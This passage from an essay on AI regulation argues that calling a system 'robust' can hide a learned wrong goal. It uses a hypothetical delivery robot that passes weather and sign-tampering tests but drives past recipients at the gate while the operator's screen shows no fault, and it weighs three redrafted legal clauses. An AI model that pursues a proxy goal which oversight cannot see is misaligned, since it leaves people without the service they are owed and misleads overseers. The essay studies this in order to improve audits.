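The most recent survey provides some evidence to the contrary. In the summer of 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits, and 84.4% agreed that auditors should identify the causes of failures inside a model, including learned shortcuts. People who want auditors to look for shortcuts presumably do not think that a good score rules them out. But agreeing with a proposal is easier than thinking of it unprompted. Also, more than half of the respondents were under 25, and about 40% had less than a year's experience in assessing robustness.

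A smaller majority, 76.6%, agreed that audits should use a shared vocabulary, and only four of the 43 proposals had less support. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that without clear definitions, auditors, developers, regulators and users may interpret the same claim differently. They base this warning on earlier publications and did not measure how their respondents understood the word.

Compliance tools may not clear up the confusion. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 tools that help companies find out what the Act requires of them. Ten covered whether a system counts as high-risk, but many didn't seem to help companies produce the evidence they would need. A small firm could therefore learn that its product must be robust but get little help working out how to prove it.

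A simple experiment could test whether the word "robust" misleads buyers. Researchers could tell one group that the first robot is robust, show another group its scores in ordinary conditions, with altered signs and in snow, and ask both groups how many of 100 parcels it would deliver to people at the gate. If the first group guessed much higher, the word would be misleading them. If both groups guessed 90, buyers would be making the same mistake from the scores alone, and new terminology would not help much.

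### Objections and replies

Specialists may reply that nobody who knows the field would assume a robust system has the right goal, and much of the literature supports them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* separates safety, which means not causing harm, from robustness, which means staying reliable when conditions are not ideal. It describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. A reader who knows this distinction won't treat a robustness certificate as a guarantee that the system has the right goal.

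But the people who buy a robot, or allow it on their pavements, often aren't specialists. Even a careful reader needs to know what the certificate covers. Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright keeps technical standards from being publicly available. A buyer may therefore learn that a product meets a standard's definition of robustness but have no easy way to look that definition up.

Engineers make the more practical objection that a well-chosen test would expose the proxy. It would, and ten deliveries to people at the gate would be enough. The first robot would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding five or more times, while the second would almost certainly do so. Some assessment guides leave room for such a test. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for developers and auditors, has a section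 on robustness that lists possible disturbances. They include sensor noise, changed weather, attacks and a target object that has moved out of place, which describes a recipient at the gate fairly well.

It is hard to choose the right test before anyone suspects the proxy. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished ships from other objects. A heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, showed that the classifier relied on the pattern of the waves instead of the ship. The developers retrained it on pictures with more varied waves. This should make it less dependent on one pattern, but if every ship in the new pictures is at sea, the classifier could still rely on water. A picture of a ship in dry dock would be a better test. The example is in the catalogue's section on reliability in normal use, so an assessor who read only the section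 on robustness would miss it.

Testers also have to record where the robot went. If the company recorded only that 12% of parcels arrived, its engineers might decide that the robot has trouble with garden paths and fit it with larger wheels.

The AI Act has other safeguards for risks that robustness tests miss. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks, and Article 14 requires human oversight. A good risk assessment could include the gate, since providers can foresee that people will stand in their gardens. However, risk managers rely on test results, and one who believes that "robust" covers the robot's goal will mark that risk as dealt with.

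Human oversight works best when a failure is visible. When the robot is at the gate, the operator's screen shows that it has reached the right address without a fault. Customer complaints would eventually correct that impression, which may be good enough for parcels. Relying on complaints would be much less acceptable for a system whose mistakes are hard to reverse, or whose victims never learn of them, like the home workers the promotion system overlooked. One practitioner in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues also warned that human review can turn into "rubber-stamping".

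The broad word also has a legal justification. Roth and colleagues explain that lawmakers use broad terms to keep laws flexible. A duty to behave as intended would cover the gate case even if its drafters had never thought of gates, while a law that mentioned only stickers and snow would not.

A broad definition can also be useful in engineering. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) counts as an adversarial attack any input that may lead to output the developers did not intend, whether the user is malicious, curious or unlucky. Motives are often unclear, and a developer can filter a chatbot's inputs without knowing them. But this definition also counts a recipient's walk to her garden gate as an attack on the delivery robot, so a company that called its robot "adversarially robust" would be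 promising to deliver to her.

The legal argument is right about the duty but doesn't address how a company shows that it has met it. A broad duty may let a court hold the company responsible after a failure. But before the sale, the company will probably follow a standard with a limited list of tests, and the broad word "robustness" makes passing those tests sound like fulfilling the whole duty. According to the Commission, which Nolte and colleagues quote, companies have to make sure that their products work anyway, but the law regulates robustness so that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures". Those operators are the least likely to test for anything beyond the list. A law can keep the broad duty and add that evidence counts only for the conditions in which it was collected.

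### Three ways to rewrite a clause

Imagine a rule with this clause: "Delivery robots shall be robust and shall behave as intended in unexpected conditions." One remedy is to use a separate term or duty for each property:

> Delivery robots shall (a) resist deliberate attempts to mislead them, (b) remain able to deliver when weather and surroundings change, and (c) keep looking for the recipient when the recipient is not in the usual place. Evidence that a robot meets one of these requirements does not count as evidence that it meets another.

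Under this clause, the first robot's scores with altered signs and in snow support (a) and (b), but the company has to produce new evidence for (c). The clause's last sentence matters most, because it rules out treating those scores as evidence that the robot has the right goal.

Separating the duties would require a good deal of drafting and lead to some disputes about boundaries. A jailbreak can be both an attack and a failure to keep the intended goal, so a similar clause for chatbots would have to allow for overlap. Testers have no general measure for (c) and would need to invent a test for each product. The new clause would also miss failures that fit none of the duties, such as a robot blocking the pavement while it waits, which the original wording might have covered. Regulators would have to translate between the new terms and the many existing documents that use "robustness" for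 several things at once.

Another remedy keeps the single word but requires anyone who uses it to state robustness of what, and to what:

> A delivery robot is robust if it hands at least 90% of parcels to their recipients when street signs have stickers on them up to the size of a hand, snow is up to ten centimetres deep, and the recipient is anywhere on the property. Nobody may advertise it as robust without stating these conditions.

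The first robot meets the first two conditions and fails the third by 78 percentage points. The clause does not need to mention goals, because it measures whether people get their parcels in a place where the robot's goal affects delivery.

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines robustness only relative to specified circumstances, and suggests that engineers can take some of these circumstances directly from the tolerances of a system's components. *A.I. Robustness* describes a trust contract, which sets out the tasks and data that a model can handle and those outside its range. In a survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 81.3% of practitioners agreed that an audit should state its scope, including what it leaves out.

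This wording covers only the conditions on the list. "Anywhere on the property", for example, does not include the neighbour's porch. A company may also train its robot only for the listed conditions. Poretschkin and colleagues warn of this problem in image classifiers, which may fail on pictures turned by 45 degrees even after training on pictures turned by 90. A legislature cannot write such a list for every product, so the remedy suits a purchase contract better than a law.

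The third remedy moves the list into a standard for the sector:

> Delivery robots shall be robust as specified in the current standard for delivery machines.

Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set principles and vocabulary for all AI systems. Standards for each domain, such as health care, would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce them, depending on the use, the data and the type of model. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended practices, benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, which are trials that authorities supervise under realistic conditions. Providers could add their experiences and suggest new methods, which would serve as informal advice until the next official update.

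For delivery robots, the repository might be the most valuable of the three clauses, because it is the only one that gives companies a way to share what they discover. The first company whose robot ignored somebody at a gate could describe the test that revealed the problem, and every other company could run it within days.

However, somebody would have to write and maintain all these documents. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Commission's own research centre wants a small number of general standards, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary, but also wants them to be clear enough for particular uses. They doubt that standards can be both that general and that clear. Companies may also hesitate to publish their failures where competitors can read them. And because the proposal treats robustness as stable performance, a sector's list could include a wrong goal only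 as a condition, such as "recipient away from the door", and only if an expert thought of it or a company reported it.

The study of the driverless train shows how specific a sector's requirements can be. For the component that finds the track in camera images, Schnitzer and colleagues list sensor noise, bad light, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the picture. The component has to meet a separate threshold for each condition. Fog is included because trains run in it, but a vehicle used only inside a factory would not need that test. They left out attacks, which they judged very unlikely, and require a written justification approved by experts in safety, AI and railways. Since nobody can prove that the list is complete, they also require a search for unknown conditions that would lower performance.

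The remedies can work together. A law could impose the separate duties and the rule about evidence, a sector's standard could list the conditions, and a contract could set the percentages. All of them require somebody to write down what the system is for, which is harder than it sounds. The people who labelled pictures for the train's developers first needed to know whether "track" meant the metal rails or the whole structure. The drafters of a standard for delivery robots would have to decide whether a robot should find the recipient, anybody in the household, or just the address. If they chose the address, the robot that drives past people at the gate would have the right goal.
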